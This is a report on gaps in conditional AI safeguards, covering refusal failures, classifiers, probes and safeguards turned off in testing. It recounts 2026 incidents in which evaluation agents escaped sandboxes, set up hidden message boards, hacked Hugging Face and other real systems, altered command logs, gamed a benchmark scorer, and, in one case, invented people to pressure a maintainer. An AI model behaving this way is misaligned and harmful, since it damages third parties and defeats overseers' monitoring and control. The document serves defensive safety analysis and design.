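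*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls made by the open models it tested came with a genuine written refusal. Training on written refusals alone carried over to tool calls in some models but not cleanly in others. Developers therefore have to measure tool calls directly.

### Long inputs

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many now accept a million or more at once. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents still refuse harmful tasks when the input is very long. They used the easiest version of AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with simulated tools, so that difficulty would not obscure the results. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on the task's subject or descriptions of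 other tasks.

With random padding after the task, the four models behaved quite differently.

| Model | Refusals as padding increased | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near its limit | Fell by about 10 points |
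| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The range for Grok reflects a discrepancy in the paper, whose abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens while its results section describes a fall by half. Grok's refusals started to decline after 5,000 tokens, but its performance collapsed only after 50,000. The gap is more likely to matter between those lengths, where the model refuses less and can still do the tasks. With either figure, the longest inputs were probably not the most dangerous, because Grok could no longer do even harmless tasks at that length.

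GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals do not clearly make it safer either. Its performance on harmless tasks halved over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens it refused less than at 200,000. A developer who saw only the rise from 5% to 40% might wrongly conclude that its safeguards covered long inputs well.

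The kind of padding and its position also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and worst when it consisted of other task descriptions. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability faster when the padding came after the task. A test that uses one kind of padding in one position can miss a gap that another kind or position would reveal. A small share of refusals came only after the agent had started work and might already have called a tool.

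### Harmful aims the model has to infer

Sometimes no single passage contains the harmful request. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared 100 harmful requests stated outright with the same requests broken into fragments. The fragments all arrived in one input, rather than across several turns or accounts, and the final question was neutral. They tested 15 models, both with no surrounding text and with the fragments scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of old books.

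When the request was explicit, the models gave safe responses 100% of the time with no surrounding text and 95% of the time at 64,000 tokens. When they had to infer the request, they gave safe responses an average of 55% of the time with no surrounding text and 42% at 64,000 tokens. The problem was therefore already present without surrounding text, and length made it worse. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses in 75% to 82% of the inferred cases, depending on how the fragments fitted together, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2% to 14%.

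Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if a judge model rated it as fully serving the harmful aim. Muddled or partial answers therefore counted as safe, so the true refusal rates could be lower than these figures.

GPT-OSS-20B almost always worked out harmless aims from similar fragments, even at 64,000 tokens, so the difficulty of the puzzle does not explain the models' failures. Longer reasoning helped. At 64,000 tokens, the larger GPT-OSS-120B responded safely 12% of the time with little reasoning and 63% with a lot. In the smaller model's written reasoning, the most common failure at low effort was to assemble the request without identifying it as harmful. This differs from the language gap, where the models' internal activity usually did reflect the harm.

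Fu and colleagues also tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had given extra safety training.

| Model | Safe when explicit | Safe when inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both versions look perfect on explicit requests, but the extra training left many inferred cases uncovered, especially in STAR-1, and made both models refuse more than a third of a separate set of harmless prompts.

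Results from a different training method suggest that models can be made safer without refusing more harmless requests. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes giving models a written set of safety rules, letting them decide when to consult it, and rewarding them both for safe answers and for answering harmless requests. Qwen3-8B's average safety score rose from 68.9% to 99.0%, and its wrongful refusals fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.3%. With STAR-1's training data, the same model scored 91.2% on safety and wrongly refused 18.9% of harmless requests.

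The result would be stronger with an independent judge, because the model that graded the final answers also supplied the reward during training. Wong and colleagues' experiments showed how a model can learn to satisfy a particular judge. Wang's benchmarks also don't test aims scattered through long documents, so the method may not close that gap.

### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Someone in distress may reach this gap by continuing to talk, without trying to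 get around the safeguards.

OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes made in May 2026, including training the model to connect warning signs across a conversation and using short "safety summaries" to carry relevant facts into later conversations for a limited time. In long single conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

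Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell from those percentages how much of the gap remains. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The changes cover only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity later.

### Adding classifiers

Developers can use classifiers to stop what the model fails to refuse. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer, usually while the model is still generating it. An output classifier can extend coverage to unfamiliar requests because it can catch a recognizably harmful answer however the user asked for it. Coverage can still depend on the user and the medium. In 2025, OpenAI blocked images of self-harm for everyone but applied stronger filters to minors and, for text, to logged-out users.

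Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used both types of classifier. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Attackers then found a gap between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that hid the request among harmless material and had the model disguise its answer, so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone.

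Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a cheap first stage to screen everything and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive second stage. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and a fraction q goes on to the second, the average cost is:

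c₁ + q × c₂

If the second stage uses one unit of compute (c₂ = 1), a first stage that uses a third as much and passes on 10% of traffic gives an average of 0.43. The final system replaced that first stage with a probe, which reads the model's existing internal activity with almost no extra compute, and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This reduced the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

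| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last system refused one query in 2,000, and some of those refusals may have been correct. Testers found one serious attack on it in about 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the earliest system, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the fall in cost than for the gain in robustness over that system.

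The two-stage design is itself a conditional safeguard. The stronger classifier runs only when the first-stage probe raises a flag, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches it. The system also covers only the subjects its developers trained it on.

Even an incomplete classifier can make a gap less valuable to attackers, because disguising a request can weaken the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test under two of the disguises that attackers had used. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. In the payoff model, that loss is part of k. The loss differed enough between the two disguises that attackers may well find others that reduce performance less.

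### Classifiers that miss long inputs

Classifiers also learn from particular kinds of text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers then tested the probes on attacks embedded in large amounts of code, and on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

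| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

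Averaging explains the near-total failure in the first row. If each token in a 100-token harmful passage scores 1 and the other 999,900 tokens score 0, the average is 0.0001, which is too low for any usable threshold to catch. Looking only at the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a few of a million harmless tokens are likely to score high by accident. The ten-token window removes most of those false alarms by requiring several suspicious tokens together.

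Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and the window probe worked nearly as well without it. Kramár and colleagues improved accuracy further by using a language model to classify the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain. None of these methods solved the problem of disguised attacks. The window probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

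The newest figures come from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), in which Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. They labelled each request, action or explanation in a conversation separately so that the probe would learn where the harm occurs instead of flagging the whole conversation. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful parts, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text. Running it on one extra processor slowed Beam by only 0.6% when serving 64 users.

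In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, adding the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The lower figure is probably optimistic, because the attackers had been working against Beam without the probe and could not adapt to it. The estimate also counts an attack as blocked if the probe raised a flag at any point before the response ended, even though part of the answer might already have reached the user.

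Alfano and colleagues set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations. Anthropic's 0.05% isn't comparable because it comes from ordinary traffic, where most requests look nothing like an attack. A company whose customers are security professionals would see many more of the difficult cases, so its false-alarm rate could be far higher than a general-purpose chatbot's.

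## Covering every mode: testing, internal use and public release

A safeguard's coverage also depends on the mode in which a model runs. AI companies deliberately switch classifiers off when they test new models, so even a classifier that works in every language and at every length offers no protection during those tests. Public products usually have the most safeguards. Training runs, evaluations and research prototypes often have fewer, even though the models involved can be more capable than any that customers can use.

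### Why developers switch safeguards off

A developer has to know what a model can do before deciding what safeguards it needs. If a cybersecurity test runs with the classifiers on, a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the classifiers blocked its answers. Running the test with the classifiers off measures the model's own ability. The developer needs this measurement because jailbreaks sometimes get past classifiers, and it helps show how much help an attacker would then receive.

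The same reasoning can justify relaxing other protections. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models open internet access in its cybersecurity tests because a capable human attacker would have it (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) defends testing without the usual safeguards, but adds that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

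That condition is hard to check in a hacking test. The developer runs the test because nobody yet knows how well the model can break into computer systems, and the sandbox that contains the model is itself a computer system. Anyone who relies on the sandbox alone is therefore assuming a limit on the ability the test is meant to measure.

### The warnings before July

The trouble at OpenAI began in training, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent without internet access an impossible spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent tried to get around the block by making Artifactory, the service that supplied software packages, fetch material from outside. That attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using information they had shared on their improvised message board.

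An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at about that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The alert came the next day, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. This time, responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline, removed the shared credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

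People at OpenAI had seen part of the problem three times in six weeks. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so they treated the outage as a security flaw to patch. They closed the route the agents had used but did not address what had led the agents to look for one.

The patch held only briefly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found during six days at OpenAI. The earliest runs in their records began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had reached the public internet again through Artifactory. Rebuilding the service had erased the old messages. But the research model behind most of the later activity had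 trained while the message board and the internet access existed, and training had reinforced such behaviour.

### The intrusion and its discovery

On 8 July agents started a new message board by writing messages into folder names. Two days later one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and posted them for the others. From 11 to 13 July the agents combined such credentials with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

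Axios' *Scoop* says Hugging Face reported that the only customer assets the agents accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 in the attack. About 95% of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its classifiers.

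No safeguard at OpenAI stopped the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

On 19 July, eleven days after the agents got back onto the internet, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about them. By then they were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. They found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

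### Impossible tasks and long runs

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of them correctly. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

METR reports that the benchmark's creators estimate 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that nobody had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had earned credit on some of these tasks by another method. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's scoring checked only whether the agent submitted the right answer, known as a flag, and not how the agent found it.

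Within hours of starting the new message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they expected to fail it. They did not know that OpenAI had not installed this check, and much of what they did next was an effort to fool it.

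In the payoff model, honest work on an impossible task yields nothing (v = 0). The agents believed that a flag obtained by a shortcut would bring a penalty, which made hiding the shortcut worthwhile. OpenAI at first described the attack on Hugging Face as a search for test solutions. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 participants who joined in the busiest hour. The agents classified about 60 as mainly wanting to learn how the scorer worked and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The researchers did not check these classifications closely and found that the two motives often overlapped.

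Agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI gave the agents a range of allowances, some far larger than its products offer. Part of the increase could come simply from running for longer. An agent with a 1% chance of finding the board each hour has a 10% chance over ten hours and a 39% chance over fifty. But some agents also changed course as they worked. The one that started the July board discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory, then spent another seven hours on its task before it concluded that the task was impossible and used a folder name to ask for help.

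The presence of other agents also made a difference. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some of those that considered it thought they had no way to do it.

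### What the missing safeguards might have done

OpenAI later tested several of its production safeguards on this kind of activity and found that its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is a weak result because the benchmark requires working exploits, which the classifiers are designed to stop, so they would have blocked the evaluation as well as the attack.

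A more informative test used the production harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and directs its work) and the production system prompt (standing instructions that include advice to stay within bounds). OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could be more than a hundred times lower with this setup than with the short, generic instructions it uses for research models. A capable model can still write an exploit with the production harness and prompt, so OpenAI might have used both and measured that ability almost as well.

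The figure comes from preliminary experiments, and "could fall" describes a favourable case rather than an average. OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs. Even a hundredfold reduction can be too small when there are many agents, and METR says that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. If 20,000 agents each had a 5% chance of attacking infrastructure, about 1,000 would attack. Cutting the chance to 0.05% would leave about ten attackers, and the probability of at least one would still exceed 99.9%. Ten would probably do far less damage than 1,000, though a single agent was enough to start the message board.

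OpenAI also replayed records of the incident through auto-review, a feature in which a second model checks an agent's riskier commands before they run. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. A replay can't show whether the agents would have tried something else after a refusal, as they did after the July patch. OpenAI published no false-alarm rate, which would matter in an evaluation where legitimate work looks like an attack.

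METR's findings support parts of this account but do not verify the figures. METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope. METR says only that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The best independent support is for the chain-of-thought monitors. METR found that agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer and showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty of evidence to flag.

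A monitor that read only commands and their results would have been less reliable, because the agents developed ways to make one command appear in the record while another ran. METR found altered results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The alterations were all small, obvious experiments, and setting them up left traces. OpenAI, however, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two organizations may be describing different logs, but the disagreement should be resolved before anyone relies on those records alone.

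METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

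### Incidents at outside testers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its evaluation runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. All six took place in tests built by Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. In the most troubling case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

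Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so spot checks would almost certainly have missed them. When Anthropic contacted the two affected organizations it could reach, neither had noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI's models had a similar accident at Irregular. In tests of both companies' models, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and the models attacked that website. OpenAI (2026) says its model exploited a basic weakness and did not have to escape from anything.

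Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving the internet open and the developers' classifiers off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The sandbox held throughout, but it protected only AISI's own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its models ran without cyber safeguards by design at both AISI and Irregular.

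| Test | Boundary that remained | Why it failed | First detection by the tester or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Sandbox with access to a package service | Agents exploited unknown flaws in the service | Security alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | No internet access | Misconfiguration left it open | A review in July found incidents from as early as April, and Anthropic found the January one in August |
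| OpenAI's models at Irregular | No internet access | Misconfiguration left it open | Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Instructions about which networks to attack | Agents went beyond them | Alert about unusual traffic on 28 July, after three days |

In each test, a single boundary separated the agents from outsiders, and nobody had a live monitor to stop an agent that crossed it. Such a monitor could have helped in every test. The boundaries failed for different reasons, so a stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI but not AISI, and checking the network settings would have helped Irregular but not OpenAI.

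Such a monitor must also detect the behaviour reliably. Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. It reports that its live blocking monitors catch the behaviour reliably and that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a later public model, would have blocked all three. The classifiers that stop dangerous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two. New monitors that read the chain of thought after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. This miss is a reason not to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring alone, however well it would have worked on OpenAI's unusually frank agents.

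### Weighing the measurement against the risk

Despite these incidents, developers still have good reason to switch off classifiers in capability tests. A developer that never did so would have to guess how dangerous a model becomes when someone gets past the classifiers, and underestimating the danger could put far more people at risk than a badly contained test would. AISI and Anthropic still defend such testing.

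The incidents do count against removing every other safeguard at the same time. A monitor that can stop the run need not change a well-behaved agent's score. Instructions that name the permitted targets don't reduce an agent's hacking skill. Neither Anthropic's prompts nor Irregular's network settings limited the models to the simulated targets. AISI's prompt listed permitted networks and some forbidden systems but gave no rules for using the internet.

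An agent without internet access can't do everything a human attacker could, but network restrictions may limit tests less than they seem to. AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools, and a list of approved download sites would have met much of that need. AISI now plans finer network controls for its hacking exercises and says that staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

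Loose controls can also make test results less accurate. An agent that passed ExploitGym by submitting a flag it had worked out from public code would have earned a high score for the wrong skill. A monitor that caught this would have made the test safer and its result more accurate.

A developer who wants to know how a model behaves without restraints, rather than what it can do, can still test it without putting real people at risk. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These rates are only a rough guide, because models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently in real use.

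Compensating controls are the substitute protections that a developer adds when it turns the usual ones off. Another reason to use them is that the developer benefits from the measurement, while the harm can fall on a company or a volunteer programmer who never agreed to take part. Monitoring takes computing power and staff time and interrupts the developer's runs, but that burden is small compared with an incident like July's, after which OpenAI paused much of its research.

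A second layer reduces the risk most when it can fail independently of the first. If a sandbox has a 5% chance of failing during a test and a monitor has a 20% chance of missing the escape, the chance that both fail is 1%, provided one failure does not make the other more likely. OpenAI's incident shows how that assumption can fail. On 19 July, agents that had gained access to its research systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A monitor that runs on the same systems as the sandbox, or depends on the same credentials, may fail when the sandbox does.

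### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's main change to coverage was to extend its chain-of-thought monitors.

| Internal use | Monitored before the incident | Monitoring required since |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Many runs of frontier models | All runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evaluations with tools | Not the ExploitGym runs in the incident | All evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
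| Other work with tools, such as coding | Most use of internal coding agents | All use of models in the newer, more capable Astra class |

This covers runs like those of the July agents, but the new rule is also conditional, because it applies only to models above a capability threshold. Developers learn how capable a model is by testing it, so during the first tests they have to guess whether it passes the threshold. If they guess too low, the monitors stay off for the same kind of run that caused the trouble in July. Treating every untested model as if it were above the threshold would avoid this. OpenAI says its longer-term goal is to cover all work in which a model has tools, which would remove the threshold.

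The company also set targets for responding to alerts. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If everyone meets these targets, a dangerous run would last about an hour after detection, compared with the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert, so that the safeguard would fail closed.

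On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops a run unless somebody can show that the run is safe. But the rule applies to alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI is writing further rules on when to escalate security signals, including signs of unauthorized coordination between agents. Those rules will guide how staff classify the next ambiguous alert.

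To contain the agents, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls. It removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident began, and it bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet through any intermediate service. It is also using its own models to search these defences for weaknesses.

Other changes address the agents' incentives. OpenAI is training models with graders that reward them for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the payoff model, this raises v for an impossible task above zero, so an agent gains something by giving up. OpenAI is also training agents to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. AISI addressed impossible tasks more directly by adding checks that each task has a solution within the rules, after faulty prompts led some of its agents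 to believe there was none. These checks will help only partly, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the information they needed.

These measures slowed OpenAI's work considerably. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. METR did not assess the planned fixes, so the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI.

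OpenAI's internal rules also do not automatically apply when someone else runs the test. In August the company said it would review how it and its outside partners agree on internet access, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

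## Choosing a design that closes the gap

There are seven main ways to close a gap or make it less useful to an optimizer. A designer should first try to remove the condition, because then it can't leave anything uncovered. The other six apply when the condition has to stay, and most real systems need several of them.

Suppose a company's coding agent works day and night on a test system and on production, the live system that customers use. A person must approve a command before it runs, but only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, only if the command is longer than 200 characters, and only in production. The company set these conditions because approvers go home at five, long commands looked more dangerous, and mistakes on the test system seemed less harmful.

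| Situation | What happens before the command runs |
|---|---|
| Production, office hours, long command | A person approves it |
| Production, office hours, short command | Nothing |
| Production, nights and weekends | Nothing |
| Test system, any time | Nothing |
| Nobody answers the approval request | The command runs after ten minutes |
| The agent passes the work to a sub-agent | Nothing |
| An engineer has switched approval off | Nothing, until someone switches it back on |

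Office hours make up 40 of the week's 168 hours, so an agent working at a steady pace runs 24% of its commands in that time. If 20% of its commands are long, 30% go to production and the three conditions are independent, a person sees 0.24 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.4% of the commands. The length condition is the least useful of the three. A command that deletes a home directory can be eight characters long, and the agent can put a long command in a file and run the file with a short one.

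### Check every action where it takes effect

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for secure computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object. The paper applies this principle to normal operation and also to start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers often leave safeguards off.

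The check also has to be somewhere the agent can't avoid it, so a prompt can't be relied on. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* drew on 20 interviews and a survey of 80 other practitioners. It recommends enforcing high-risk limits below the prompt by intercepting tool calls, minimizing the agent's access, sandboxing it and requiring explicit human authorization. One interviewee described a production agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages.

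In the survey, 80.8% of builders rated enforcement below the prompt as effective, but their ratings don't show how often such limits hold. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a file of written rules with an enforced gate across four coding agents. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, and one agent tried the same forbidden action seven times. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are too small to establish much, and the study's analysis was inconclusive for every comparison.

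The evidence is better for enforcement at a lower level. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, intercepted system calls, the requests that any program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or send data. In one of their attacks, a tool checks a code change as described but also deletes a file of password data. The request looks harmless in the agent's tool calls, so a monitor that reads only those would miss the attack, and one that kills the process after detecting the deletion would be too late to save the file. AgentBouncer prevents the deletion by using a language model to assess whether each unfamiliar system call is safe and necessary for the task before the call runs.

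The checks reduced the attack success rate from 99.4% to 10.6% across 340 attacks. The agent still completed 73% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 71% when unprotected, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed. The checks added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task.

Even this design doesn't send every call to the language model. To save time, preset rules and remembered decisions settle many of them. Permission for one file can extend to everything in a folder, and the language model then never judges later requests of that kind in that folder. Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised scepticism about remembering the results of earlier checks to save time.

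A universal check is also limited by its rules, because a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy (*Agenra*, 2026). If an attacker has changed an address in a trusted directory, the monitor can apply its rules correctly and still let the agent send data to the wrong person.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that complete mediation had "failed to thrive", while giving programs minimal access had become standard security practice. AgentBouncer's checks add little overhead, which suggests that complete mediation is now practical for at least some agents.

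For the coding agent, the company puts an automatic check in the program that executes commands. The check covers every command, whatever its length, time or destination. It treats any command that would reach production as a production command, even if the agent sends it from the test system. A person can't approve every command at every hour, so human approval still needs a condition.

### Make protection the default

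If a safeguard has to be conditional, it should act unless someone has made an exception. This default blocks even actions nobody thought of, as the Arbital entry argues. Its mistakes are also easier to notice, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, because people soon complain when they are wrongly refused but may not notice when something is wrongly allowed.

An exception should specify what it permits, cover no more than the task needs, and expire. In an example from *Trident* (2026), an agent has to pay a caterer. Once the agent finds the caterer in the company's vendor records, the system permits one payment to the account on file, and the permission ends once the payment succeeds. If no rule covers a proposed action, the system asks the user.

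Exceptions without an expiry date accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. People may also make a lasting exception without realizing it. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) describes how a reply to a permission request can change a coding agent's saved policy.

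Neither the agent nor a stranger whose files it reads should be able to create an exception to the safeguard. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot switch a session into either of the two riskier permission modes. Otherwise, someone could disable the safeguard by sending the user a project to work on.

This approach requires people to handle requests for exceptions. If they take too long, their colleagues will ask for broad exceptions to avoid asking again, which will reopen the gap.

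In the example, every production command that changes data now needs a person's approval, day or night, unless it is on a short list. The list might allow the agent to restart one named service. Each entry expires after one use or at the end of the shift.

### Block when information is missing

The company's old approval step fails open, which means a command runs after ten minutes if nobody answers. An agent that learns this can send its riskiest requests at lunchtime, when reviewers are likely to be away. If the step fails closed, the command waits until someone approves it.

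Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar rule. In auto mode, a classifier replaces most requests for human approval. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If it is running where there is nobody to ask, the process ends.

Failing closed holds up work during every outage. An approval service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. Failing open avoids that delay, but anyone who can crash the service can then choose when the company is unprotected.

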